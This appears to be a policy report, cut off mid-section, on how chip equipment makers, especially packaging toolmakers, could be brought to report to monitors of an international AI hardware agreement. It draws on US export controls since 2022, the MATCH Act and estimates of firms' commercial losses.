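# Securing chip equipment makers' cooperation with monitors of an AI agreement: lost customers, trade secrets and liability

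## What monitors would ask of chip equipment makers

Chip equipment makers, or toolmakers, build, sell and repair the machines that other companies use to make computer chips. An international agreement to limit AI hardware would have to count the chips that AI systems run on, and a government that meant to cheat would need machines to make more of them. The firm that sold a machine usually knows where it went. The designers of an agreement therefore have a reason to involve toolmakers, who could tell a monitor (the national or international body that checks whether states keep the agreement) where their machines are and who runs them.

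*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from an Oxford research group, argues that the political feasibility of AI agreements can depend on how well each state can tell whether the others are complying. Toolmakers' records could help states do this, but they contain commercial information about customers, many of them in China, and toolmakers have reasons to keep it private.

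### Packaging tools and their makers

Chipmaking has two stages. First, a factory, or fab, builds circuits on a wafer, a thin disk of silicon. An advanced chip takes hundreds of process steps on dozens of distinct machines, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the US think tank IAPS. In the second stage, packaging, machines thin the wafer, cut it into separate chips (dies), stack or join them, enclose them and inspect the result.

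Packaging was long the cheap end of the business, but AI processors changed that because they need a lot of memory very close by. They usually get it from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor, and much of the difficulty in making HBM is in the packaging. The memory maker etches thousands of narrow holes into each memory wafer and fills them with metal so that signals can travel vertically. A grinder thins the wafer from behind to a few tens of micrometres, and a saw or laser cuts it into dies. A die bonder then aligns each die with the one beneath and joins them, until the stack is eight, twelve or sixteen dies high. Resin fills the gaps. One bad joint can ruin a stack, so inspection machines check for cracks and misalignment during the process. Other bonders later set several finished stacks beside the processor on a shared slab of wiring.

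Disco, in Japan, leads in grinders and dicing saws. The main makers of die bonders are Hanmi Semiconductor in South Korea, ASMPT in Singapore, BE Semiconductor Industries (Besi) in the Netherlands, and Kulicke & Soffa, which has headquarters in Singapore and the United States. EV Group in Austria and SÜSS MicroTec in Germany sell machines that bond whole wafers. Towa, in Japan, makes the presses that enclose chips in resin. Camtek in Israel and KLA and Onto Innovation in the United States supply inspection tools. Chinese firms have begun to sell their own packaging tools.

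According to *Preserving the Chokepoints*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, only a handful of firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make advanced chipmaking equipment. Those three governments could cover most of the machines in an advanced fab, but they could not speak for packaging toolmakers such as Hanmi and ASMPT. A scheme for packaging tools would also need the governments of South Korea and Singapore, and probably those of Germany, Austria and Israel.

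### What a toolmaker knows about a customer

A toolmaker's files on one customer range from facts the customer might put in a press release to facts it would sue to protect. In rising order of sensitivity:

| Record | What a monitor could learn | Why the customer might object |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Buyer, model, number of machines, date | Rivals could infer expansion plans |
| Serial number | The identity of one machine, even after a resale | Makes every later record traceable |
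| Installation site | The building that houses the machine | Exposes plants the owner has not announced |
| Service visits | Whether the machine is still there and running, and who operates it | Frequent visits hint at production trouble |
| Parts orders | Roughly how hard the machine works | Gives away output |
| Process data | Settings, yields and output figures | Shows how the customer makes its chips |

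Toolmakers can give monitors overall sales figures. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, breaks down five big toolmakers' China sales by restricted and by state-owned customers, with figures for the non-US firms running into March and April 2025. Toolmakers' records of what happens to machines after the sale are less complete. Owners resell machines through brokers. Large chipmakers do some of their own repairs or buy parts elsewhere, and many keep process data on their own networks and show a visiting engineer only what the repair calls for. What a toolmaker knows about a machine after selling it therefore depends on the customer continuing to ask for service.

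How far down the list would a monitor have to go? Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest that inspectors could put a ceiling on a fab's output by counting its lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. The same arithmetic works for bonders. Suppose a plant has N bonders, each placing r dies an hour for h hours a year, with k dies to a stack and a fraction y of the stacks in working order. Its yearly output of HBM stacks is then about

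N × r × h × y ÷ k

In an example with invented figures, ten bonders each process 300 dies an hour for 7,000 hours. With twelve dies to a stack and no failures, they produce 1.75 million stacks, enough for about 219,000 AI processors with eight stacks each. If only 70% of the stacks work, there are enough for about 153,000 processors.

Sales and site records supply N. The other terms come from parts orders and process data, or from assumptions. A monitor that only wants an upper limit on output can use the machine's rated speed and assume that it never stops or fails, without needing the customer's secrets. That limit will be too high, sometimes by a lot, since a bonder may be used for products unrelated to AI. A monitor that wants to know what the plant actually made needs the data at the bottom of the table, which customers will most resist sharing. To find an undeclared plant, a monitor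 mostly needs N and an address.

### What the verification proposals ask for

The most specific request comes from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban large AI training runs and put AI chips under monitoring, overseen by a coalition led by the United States and China. Its definition of AI chip manufacturing equipment includes advanced-packaging equipment but leaves the full list to an annex. The coalition's technical body would coordinate monitoring of HBM fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly, and production would stop wherever tracking was not feasible.

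The treaty treats equipment more strictly than chips. Sales of AI chips between parties to the treaty carry a presumption of approval, but a sale of chipmaking machines needs a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The Council must first weigh the risk that the buyer's country will divert the machine or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues sensibly point out that a chip is useful for a few years while a factory goes on producing for many, and they worry about a country that joins, builds a chip industry and then withdraws. The rule also covers sales within a country, so Hanmi could not sell an HBM bonder to a memory maker in its own country unless the United States and China both agreed.

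The draft's threshold for chips shows why a few stray machines would matter. It forbids anyone to gather computing power above that of 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI processor, outside monitored facilities. On the invented figures above, one undeclared bonder could supply memory for more than 20,000 processors a year. (It could not supply the processors, of course, and a cheat would need those too.)

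*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers more of the supply chain. Key producers would register their facilities with a central verifier, and firms would keep chain-of-custody records of each transfer and period of storage. Inspectors would visit fabs, audit inventories and interview employees, and members would share a list of countries to which exports needed an international licence. Scher and Thiergart concede that these shared controls would be hard to protect against a member that later decided to break them. They think tracking critical machines could probably prevent covert chip production for years, but they are referring to lithography tools that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. Several companies in several countries make bonders, so the same confidence does not apply to packaging.

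Wasil and colleagues describe two methods that bypass the supplier. Customs officers would look for imports of hardware far beyond what a country's declared facilities need, and banks would flag large or odd purchases of AI hardware, much as they already report suspicious payments. Both methods provide less detail than the supplier's own records, because a customs entry shows that a machine crossed a border but not which building it ended up in.

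The proposals focus mainly on why governments would cooperate, rather than why toolmakers would. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would impose costs on industry and might leak sensitive information, but the incentive they describe is for states, which may keep making and using AI chips if they join. To bind companies, they point to domestic law, citing the 1998 statute that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to US firms. They mention compensating Americans whose chips the government takes under the treaty, but those are chip owners, not sellers of equipment such as bonders. Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will from the start. One of the three groups of methods in Wasil and colleagues depends on agreements that include the major hardware manufacturers, but when they discuss its difficulties, they write about persuading nations.

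So the firm's cooperation is treated as something its government will secure. That may be enough for the basic facts of a sale, since the government can check them against customs records. It is less reliable for other information, because the toolmaker decides how carefully to track resold machines and whether an engineer's remark about a half-empty cleanroom reaches the people who write reports. A firm that complies grudgingly can satisfy the letter of most laws while telling the monitor very little.

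### The export-control rules behind the evidence

Most of what outsiders know about toolmakers under this kind of pressure comes from US export controls on China, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs. An export licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. Where a rule sets a "presumption of denial", applicants should expect a refusal. The Entity List names parties that nobody may send controlled goods to without a licence.

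On 7 October 2022 BIS restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The same package bars "US persons" from supporting the development or production of advanced chips at Chinese fabs without a licence. The term includes American companies, citizens and permanent residents, wherever they work. Servicing counts as support, so the rule can apply to an American engineer who repairs a foreign-made machine.

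These rules are effective because Chinese fabs have few alternatives. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the reliance of nearly every Chinese chip factory on US equipment the lynchpin of the October policy. Washington also claims authority over some foreign-made equipment but exempts key allies, as McGuire (2025) told a committee of the US House of Representatives. Toolmakers in the exempt countries answer mainly to their own governments. McGuire puts equipment at 70–80% of the capital cost of an advanced fab, which suggests that a complete list of a fab's purchases would reveal a lot about it.

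### Withholding service and reporting information

A monitor would ask toolmakers to keep selling and servicing equipment and to pass on what they see. American firms quickly pulled staff out of Chinese plants after the October 2022 rules, but this doesn't show that toolmakers would cooperate with a monitor, because those rules required them to stop doing something.

A firm that withholds service loses the income at once, and the customer knows what happened and which government to blame. A firm that reports on a customer loses income only if the customer knows about the reporting and prefers a supplier that keeps quiet. Unlike withholding service, reporting discloses information, which may be inaccurate or breach a confidentiality clause. Toolmakers' compliance with the 2022 rules is therefore decent evidence that they follow their governments' orders even when they lose income, but weak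 evidence of how they would behave as informants.

A toolmaker applying to BIS for an export license must already say who will use the machine and for what. It tells only one government, before the sale, and the buyer knows it has to. Regular reports on machines that customers installed years ago, sent to a body that includes foreign governments, would go much further.

The two requests also conflict. Once a toolmaker's engineers stop visiting a plant, the company can no longer keep track of the machines inside it, and within a few years its records show only where the machines used to be. A government will therefore have to choose between using toolmakers to cripple a plant and using them to monitor it.

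### Party or target

A toolmaker's position depends almost entirely on whether the country where its machines are installed has agreed to the monitoring. Wasil and colleagues divide monitoring methods into those that need no consent from the suspected country, such as satellite images and customs data, and those that need its permission, such as inspections of chip plants. A toolmaker has information of both kinds. It keeps its sales records at home, where the other country can't block access to them, but it has service records only because customers there keep giving it access to the machines.

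If China is a party to the agreement, it has declared its packaging plants and accepted checks on them, and the toolmaker's report is used to confirm the declaration. Chinese law can require chipmakers to allow the report. If every toolmaker has to file one, a customer gains nothing by switching toolmakers. The remaining arguments are about how much detail the report contains and what happens when it is wrong.

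If China has not signed an agreement, and the United States and its allies want to monitor it through their toolmakers, the same report starts to look like intelligence work. The customer never agreed to it, the customer's government may punish the toolmaker for it, and every Chinese chipmaker has a new reason to buy Chinese tools. The customer and its government may also be hard to tell apart. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that most of the five toolmakers' revenue from China in 2024 came from state-owned enterprises, and that the share of each firm's worldwide revenue from such customers had more than doubled since 2022.

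The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is written for the first situation. It sets a presumption of denial on equipment sales to countries outside the agreement, so a toolmaker would have few new machines there to report on. The toolmaker could still report on machines already installed, but its knowledge of them would become increasingly out of date.

No international agreement in force asks toolmakers to report to an AI monitor, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their proposed treaty does not yet exist. The closest working practice is the reporting of nuclear exports. Under the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that widened the powers of the International Atomic Energy Agency, states report their exports of listed nuclear equipment, including where the buyer intends to use it. Governments file the reports using facts that companies supply. The reports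 cover the sale and the intended site, which are the easier records for a toolmaker to share, but not service visits.

A toolmaker would have three objections to a fuller request. Customers in China and elsewhere might move to a supplier that does not report on them. The reports might reveal how a customer makes its chips, which the toolmaker has normally promised to keep secret. The toolmaker might also face a lawsuit or a penalty for sending a report that turned out to be wrong.

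## How equipment makers have responded to US restrictions since 2022

Since October 2022, the US government has ordered American toolmakers to stop dealing with certain Chinese plants and has pressed other governments to order their own toolmakers to do the same. American firms stopped within days. Dutch and Japanese firms kept repairing machines in the kind of plant the Americans had left, and in 2026 Congress set out to make them stop too. There is only one reported case of a toolmaker offering information to a government, and the company denies it.

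### The withdrawals of October 2022

BIS announced its rules on 7 October 2022. The limits on equipment applied at once, and the limits on what US persons could do at Chinese fabs began on 12 October, according to a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine, *BIS issues interim final rule to implement additional export controls* (2022). A toolmaker with American engineers in a Chinese plant therefore had five days, including a weekend, to decide who could stay.

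The limits on US persons applied to plants making advanced logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below, DRAM (working memory, the kind that goes into HBM) at 18 nanometres or less, or NAND (flash storage) with 128 layers or more, according to eeNews Europe. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's most advanced memory maker, was likely to be covered. Within the week, three large American toolmakers, Lam Research, KLA and Applied Materials, were pulling employees out of YMTC or preparing to, according to people familiar with the matter cited by the Taipei Times. Applied also cut its sales forecast for the quarter.

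ASML is Dutch, but it employs many people in the United States. Its American managers told those employees to stop servicing, shipping to or supporting any customer in China until further notice. They did this while ASML was still working out which fabs the US rule covered, according to a company memo cited in *Tech war* by Pan, Cao and Qu.

### Why they stopped so much so quickly

In a message quoted by eeNews Europe, ASML managers told staff to stop work for all customers in China, including those that made only older chips. The instruction was broader than the ban they described, which prohibited "certain services to advanced fabs in China".

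The instruction also covered foreign nationals living in America, and on that point ASML was following the rule. BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) defines a US person to include anyone in the United States, whatever their nationality.

ASML's caution about customers has a legal explanation too. In the same document, BIS wrote that US persons need a licence even when they do not know whether a plant makes the restricted chips. Until ASML had worked out which customers made those chips, its American staff could either stop serving the uncertain ones or apply for licences and wait. Whether this counts as over-compliance is debatable.

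Individuals could also face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully violating US export law, which gives employees a strong reason not to break it to fulfil an employer's maintenance contract.

Equipment makers took a long time to work out which customers the restrictions covered. BIS treats each building as a separate facility, so on a campus with 14-nanometre production in one building and 28-nanometre production in the next, only the first is restricted. Within a building, one restricted production line is enough to make the whole building restricted. BIS told companies to determine what a building makes from public information, the capability of the tools involved, proprietary market data and statements from the buyer.

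Several companies asked for a list of the restricted fabs instead of having to identify them themselves. They said a list would save many hours of checking, and that two exporters could investigate the same Chinese customer and reach different conclusions. BIS (2023) replied that it would add names to the Entity List as it identified them, but that the list would never be complete and exporters would still have to check for themselves. Another commenter warned that a company unable to classify a fab would probably abandon the sale, or lose it while waiting for a licence it might not need. BIS said it shared this concern but expected the problem to fade as it published guidance, as had happened with an earlier rule on military buyers.

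Toolmakers may not be able to tell a monitor reliably which plants make AI chips. ASML had long dealt with these customers but still could not say within five days which of their fabs the rule covered. Legal caution surely caused some of the delay, but lawyers would also review reports to a monitor before they went out. A monitor that asks toolmakers to classify plants should expect conflicting but defensible answers about the same building. It would do better to ask for each machine's model, serial number and building, and classify the plants itself.

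A vague duty to report, backed by personal penalties, could also backfire in the way the 2022 commenters feared. Firms might report every customer to be safe, or they might drop the customers they were unsure about and soon have nothing to report about them.

### How much work resumed

BIS published its first guidance on 28 October, sixteen days after the limits on US persons took effect. It exempted clerical and administrative work, such as arranging shipments and preparing financial documents. *Just the Facts*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, says that companies would have liked to know this earlier and that it was unclear whether all the departures from Chinese fabs had been necessary. Several companies from the United States and allied countries had meanwhile obtained authorisations to keep American staff working in China.

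A larger change came in October 2023. According to JD Supra's *Hot Topics in International Trade*, BIS exempted certain individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in listed allied countries, as long as those companies pass an ownership test. The exemption covers only individuals, and American companies are also US persons. An American employed by ASML could therefore return to work that Lam, as a company, still needed a licence to do.

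American toolmakers have kept doing business in China. Applied, Lam and KLA had a combined $19 billion in revenue there in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. But the three are still barred from servicing restricted tools in advanced Chinese fabs, according to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

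YMTC survived the loss of its American engineers. *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (IO+, 2026) reports that by November 2026, YMTC and CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, had stockpiled enough ASML lithography machines for three years of expansion. YMTC's survival is poor evidence of how a complete withdrawal of service would affect Chinese fabs, because ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, could still send engineers to them.

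### Why Dutch and Japanese firms carried on

The Netherlands and Japan tightened export controls after 2022 but concentrated on new sales. ChinaTalk reports that both governments still let their companies service machines in Chinese fabs, even models that the companies could no longer sell there. ASML and Tokyo Electron may therefore maintain lithography, deposition and etching tools in plants known to make advanced chips.

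*The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* (Lim, 2024) described a US delegation on its way to the Netherlands in April 2024. The Biden administration reportedly wanted the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines that China had bought before the Dutch controls began that January. It had also asked Japan to expand its controls and was pressing South Korea to limit tool sales. Two years later, Dutch and Japanese firms could still service the machines.

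Each firm followed the rules that applied to it, so the record doesn't show that Dutch or Japanese firms are more defiant than American ones. ASML stopped its American staff from doing the work that US rules barred them from, while the rest of the company carried on. The record suggests that toolmakers will comply if their government joins a monitoring agreement and orders them to report. If it stays out, they will probably continue as before and may gain customers from rivals that have to report.

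The gap has also changed which toolmakers know the most about China's most advanced fabs. Lam, KLA and Applied had staff inside those fabs until October 2022, and their knowledge has become increasingly out of date since. The firms with current knowledge are ASML, which has more than 300 machines in China, and Tokyo Electron. If the US government wanted toolmakers' help in monitoring advanced Chinese production, it would now have to rely on companies that answer to the Dutch and Japanese governments.

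### The offer that ASML denies

ASML offered in 2023 to be Washington's "eyes and ears" in China and the Americans refused, according to a 2025 Dutch book on the company by the journalists Diederik Baazil and Cagan Koc.

ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (20 November 2025) calls any reference to an offer to act on a government's behalf factually incorrect and "significantly misleading". ASML said it had told the book's authors in writing before publication that statements in the book were highly inaccurate. It also denied that it had knowingly broken, or would knowingly break, an agreement with the Dutch, American or any other government. Outsiders cannot settle who is right, so the book's claim should carry little weight in the design of a scheme.

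If this account were true, the offer would suggest that a toolmaker can prefer reporting on customers to losing them, and will volunteer to report if it thinks that might save its business. The refusal would suggest that the US government was the obstacle in 2023, because it valued stopping the machines more than knowing about them.

If the claim is false, the firmness of ASML's denial is more informative than the claim, because even a rumour that ASML had volunteered to watch its customers across China could make them stop letting its staff into their plants. But ASML would have the same reason to deny a true story, so we cannot tell from the denial whether the claim is true.

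In either case, the alleged offer was to help secretly against a country that had not consented, so it is weak evidence of whether ASML would file reports that China had agreed to in a treaty.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both houses of Congress to close the gap between American and allied controls. According to Tom's Hardware, the bill would ban exports of certain tools to anyone in China, mainly immersion lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and are a generation behind ASML's best. It would also restrict sales to all plants of five named Chinese companies: the chipmakers SMIC, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, and the electronics company Huawei. The restrictions would also cover repairs, spare parts and technical support for machines already in those plants.

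The bill would first give allied governments time to adopt matching rules. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would apply the American rules to their companies through the foreign direct product rule. Under that rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with US technology, which nearly every advanced tool contains.

The servicing clause has changed several times:

| Version | Service at the listed Chinese plants | Time for allies |
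|---|---|---|
| As introduced, April 2026 | Licence needed, presumption of denial | 150 days |
| Sponsors' revised draft, 16 April | Licence needed, presumption softened | 150 days |
| Senate text as described in November | Licence needed, policy of denial | 150 days, plus up to 90 |
| Text agreed for the defence bill, December | US permission needed, no outright ban | A period of negotiation |

The first two rows come from Tom's Hardware. The summary of the Senate text comes from Zhang (2026), *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, and the last row comes from Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The House committee's version had a time limit of 240 days, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against the bill by amuse on X. That equals the Senate's maximum.

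A presumption of denial is slightly less strict than a policy of denial. BIS explained in 2023 that only a presumption leaves an applicant room to argue for approval. The practical effect of the December wording on ASML would depend on how often the Commerce Department approved applications.

By July 2026 the sponsors of the MATCH Act were trying to attach it, along with two bills on AI chips, to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In early December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to include all three bills. Eastland reports that this was the last approval the sponsors needed in Congress. The defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so the MATCH Act was then likely to become law, though the White House usually lobbies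 for final changes at this stage.

### The arguments over the bill

The sponsors argue that American controls achieve little if a Chinese fab can get the same help from a Dutch or Japanese company. Another complaint is that the controls are unfair, since American toolmakers gave up work that their competitors kept. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has also warned ASML that he expects Beijing to use the company's machines to build China's own industry and then push ASML out of the market, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

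ASML has the same fear but draws the opposite conclusion. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October 2026 that the bill would speed up China's development of competing machines. ASML has an interest in saying so, since Dassen estimates that a full servicing ban would cost it 14–15% of its revenue. Chinese suppliers' share of tool sales in China did rise, from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to an estimate from the broker Bernstein in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The estimate doesn't show whether the restrictions caused the rise or Chinese industrial policy would have produced it anyway. The rise matters to a monitor in either case, because foreign toolmakers have no records of the machines that Chinese firms sell.

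The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November 2026, calling its reach into other countries "unacceptable". Its main objection is that export controls are a national decision. It prefers to judge licences case by case and to coordinate with allies voluntarily. A week after the rejection, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters during a visit to Beijing that his government was focused on stopping the bill from passing, as Zhang reports.

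If the Netherlands negotiated and signed an AI agreement, the sovereignty objection would weaken, but the commercial objection would be just as strong, and toolmakers can evidently get their governments to press it. ASML is likely to lobby hard over the scope of any reporting duty before the text is final, and then to follow whatever the Dutch government enacts.

The two sides also disagree about whether stopping service would shut down the fabs. Toolmakers keep staff at fabs full-time to calibrate machines, swap parts and do preventive maintenance, and ChinaTalk cites some experts who think the tools would be inoperable within a year without them. IO+ predicts a milder effect, with yields degrading within 12–18 months. ChinaTalk itself expects the fabs to keep running, because most of the engineers are Chinese and would stay when their employers left. Parts would be harder to replace, but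 the industry already has plenty of unauthorised suppliers, some of them working from leaked designs. None of these predictions has been tested, and people who want the ban have a reason to favour an estimate of about a year.

If fabs turned to unauthorised parts, the toolmaker's parts records would become much less useful to a monitor. The December wording could prevent some of this, because ASML would need permission for repairs but at least some of its engineers would keep going into Chinese plants. BIS can attach conditions to the licences it grants, and could require a short report on which machines the engineers found running. Beijing would probably regard that as spying, and in its 2026 decrees it already threatens foreign firms that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

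### Packaging toolmakers

Almost all of this history concerns machines that make circuits on wafers. BIS stated that the 2022 servicing restriction did not apply to plants that only assemble, test or package chips, as long as their work did not change the chips' technology level.

A supplier of equipment for testing finished chips complained that its machines still needed licences if they were in a restricted fab, even though they had no bearing on what made the chips advanced. BIS agreed, and in October 2023 it wrote an exclusion for assembly, testing and packaging into the rule itself. So in these years an American engineer could generally keep repairing a die bonder in a Chinese packaging plant while colleagues stayed away from the etching machines at YMTC. Packaging equipment makers such as Besi, Hanmi, ASMPT and Disco were therefore spared the choice that Lam and KLA faced.

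The December 2024 rules came closer to covering these companies. BIS restricted exports of HBM itself and extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking equipment. It exempted equipment shipped from Japan and the Netherlands, but not from South Korea or Singapore. Hanmi and ASMPT therefore could not count on the exemption that Disco and Besi had, although whether a particular bonder needed a licence still depended on the tool and the buyer.

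Under the December 2024 rules, Tokyo Electron, which sells wafer bonders as well as etching and deposition tools, could still service machines in advanced Chinese fabs in 2026. For the specialist packaging toolmakers, the best evidence would be whether each one stopped selling to CXMT and other Chinese firms trying to make high-bandwidth memory after December 2024, stopped servicing their machines, or carried on with tools that the rules did not cover. Anyone designing a monitoring scheme should ask the firms and their governments about this before relying on ASML's record.

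Packaging equipment makers may behave differently. Customers who object to Hanmi's reports could buy bonders from ASMPT, Besi or a Chinese maker instead, whereas ASML's customers have no other source for its most advanced machines. Korean and Singaporean firms and their governments also have less experience with this kind of order.

### Who would have to do the reporting

Toolmakers can supply their sales, site and parts records from head office, and their response to export controls since 2022 is encouraging. Firms that sell under these controls already have staff who collect and assess this kind of information about Chinese buyers, because a mistake could put the firm in breach of US law. A government could order these firms to send part of the information to a monitor.

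The threat of prison got quick results in October 2022 partly because disobedience would have been so visible. The press reported the withdrawals from YMTC within days. The same threat would do much less to stop an engineer from leaving two missing bonders out of a report on a plant visit, because head office might never find out.

The 2022 orders also went to people subject to American law, and ASML could comply by writing to its employees in the United States. Reports from inside Chinese plants would have to come from the engineers who work there, and ChinaTalk notes that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of those engineers locally. Toolmakers also commonly use subcontractors, which in China would be Chinese companies. These engineers live under Chinese law, and a customer they report on could later employ them. Nobody asked them to do anything in 2022, so the withdrawals don't show how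 they would respond to a request to report on customers.

If ASML had to leave China altogether, many of its local staff would probably stay with the machines. A lithography specialist in Hindustan Times expects that the machines would pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make its own, and that the company could hire ASML's local staff, take the machines apart and mine their data. The people who know the machines best would then work for a firm with no duty to report to anyone outside China.

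## Estimating a toolmaker's losses and setting compensation

Toolmakers will want payment for reporting on their customers if they expect the reporting to drive some away. Their accounts show roughly how much they sell in China and how profitable those sales are, but the number of customers who would leave is much harder to estimate. The best evidence comes from the internal documents of Applied Materials, which broke US export law in 2021 and 2022 while trying to keep a single Chinese chipmaker as a customer.

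### How much toolmakers sell in China

Besi, the Dutch maker of die bonders, had €204 million of revenue from China in 2024, about 34% of its total, according to Stock Analysis' *BE Semiconductor Industries N.V. (ETR:BSI)* (2025). In the twelve months to June 2025, the figure fell to €166 million, or 28%. Revenue from China may have recovered since. Besi's orders were 64% higher in the second half of 2025 than in the first, which its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) attributes partly to AI work at Chinese packaging subcontractors.

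Both percentages only approximate the share of sales at risk, because Besi sorts its sales by the location of the customer's plant. A European chipmaker's plant in China counts as Chinese, though its owner would have little reason to drop Besi for reporting. Sales to Chinese packaging companies' plants in Malaysia count as Malaysian. The serious danger for Besi is that its Chinese customers leave together, since no single customer provides more than 10% of its revenue and losing one would reduce sales by less than €60 million a year.

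ASML's exposure has been larger. Its sales to China set records while the American curbs tightened, and in 2024 they reached 41% of its machine sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. Even though ASML had no duty to report to a monitor, the share fell to 33% in 2025, and TrendForce reports that ASML expected China to provide about 20% of its total sales in 2026. Total sales include servicing, so the 20% is only roughly comparable with the earlier shares.

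Hanmi, ASMPT, Disco and Kulicke & Soffa also publish sales by region, and anyone negotiating with them should repeat the calculation for each. What a firm would lose by reporting can't be worked out from these figures, and the packaging toolmakers may not know either. Besi states that trade restrictions did not hurt its revenue or orders in 2024 or 2025. The American makers of wafer tools, by contrast, had to forecast their losses publicly in 2022.

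### What firms expected to lose in 2022

In October 2022 Lam Research announced that the new rules could cut its 2023 revenue by up to $2.5 billion. Applied Materials expected to lose between $250 million and $550 million of sales in a single quarter, as Pan and colleagues reported. Rhodium Group's *Freeze-in-Place*, an analysis by a New York research firm, put the yearly loss for four American toolmakers at between $1.4 billion and $5.2 billion:

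| Firm | China revenue before the rules | Low estimate of yearly loss | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $7.5 billion | $0.67 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Lam Research | $5.4 billion | $0.48 billion | $1.7 billion |
| KLA | $2.7 billion | $0.24 billion | $0.85 billion |
| Teradyne (test equipment) | $0.63 billion | $0.06 billion | $0.20 billion |

Rhodium assumed that each firm would lose a share of its Chinese sales equal to the restricted fabs' share of China's chipmaking capacity. The low estimate counts only Chinese-owned fabs working at 22 nanometres or below, which had 8.8% of that capacity. The high estimate adds the foreign-owned fabs, such as those of Samsung and SK Hynix, which brings the share to 32%. Rhodium also tried a method based on fabs' planned equipment spending. For the Chinese-owned fabs alone, this gave a loss of $2.8 billion in 2023, twice the low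 estimate, because advanced fabs spend more on equipment than their share of capacity suggests.

Lam's own figure was five times Rhodium's low estimate for the company and well above the high one. Lam was giving investors a worst case, and a listed company has good reasons to warn them early. But toolmakers would also give worst cases to a government that offered to pay for lost sales, and the government could not easily prove them wrong when careful outsiders disagree by a factor of two.

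Sales in China then rose. Annual revenue there for Applied, Lam and KLA was about $15.6 billion before the rules, by Rhodium's figures, and $19 billion in 2025. They might have sold even more without the restrictions, so the rise does not prove that they lost nothing. But it shows that a large restriction may not visibly reduce a firm's Chinese revenue when its other customers there are spending heavily. Rhodium noted at the time that most toolmakers had order backlogs of more than a year, so they could sell a cancelled machine to the next customer in the queue.

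### The evidence from share prices

Economists at the New York Fed and elsewhere have tried to separate the effect of export controls from other influences on a firm's sales. Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, studied 156 American companies whose Chinese customers BIS put on its restricted lists between 2010 and 2022. They compared each company's share price around the announcement with an estimate based on the market's movements. In the 20 days after the announcement, the suppliers' shares fell by 2.5% more than expected. This extra fall reduced the average supplier's market value by $857 million, or about $130 billion for all the suppliers together.

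The paper also compared the affected suppliers with firms of similar size in the same industry that sold to other Chinese customers. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their employment by 6.6%. In the three years after a listing, they did not replace the lost customers with new ones at home or in allied countries.

The study covers additions to BIS's lists across many industries, so it does not isolate the effect of the October 2022 rules. CSIS's *Collateral Damage* described it as the only prominent study of what the chip controls cost American firms. Share prices on the first trading day after BIS published the rules offer a crude check. Advisor Perspectives' *US Chipmakers Stocks Join Global Rout as Biden Expands Curbs* (2022) reported that Lam's shares fell by 6.3%, Applied's by 4.1%, KLA's by 3.1% and ASML's American-listed shares by 0.9%, while the main index of chip companies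 fell by 1.4%. The order of these falls looks right, since Lam had the gloomiest forecast and the rules barely affected ASML's Dutch staff, but one day of prices is a weak basis for a claim.

In any case, I would not use share prices to set compensation. Investors react to what they think the government will do next as well as to what it has done, and a treasury has no reason to pay a company for its shareholders' worries about future policy. The 2.5% also reflects a ban on unlicensed sales, which a reporting duty would not impose, so it is better read as an upper limit on how far such a duty would lower share prices.

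One of the study's results does carry over to reporting. The suppliers cut existing ties, and formed fewer new ones, with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, probably because they feared further controls or worried that the goods would end up with a listed firm. A report on one customer could similarly hurt a toolmaker's business with others, if they hear of it and wonder what the toolmaker has reported about them.

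### What Applied Materials did to keep SMIC

In September 2020 SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, regarded Applied Materials as its most important partner in the industry. SMIC had bought 180 machines from Applied since 2016, for about $1.4 billion. The machines it wanted next included ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into a wafer to change how it conducts electricity. Applied built the implanters' main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and normally shipped them directly to the customer.

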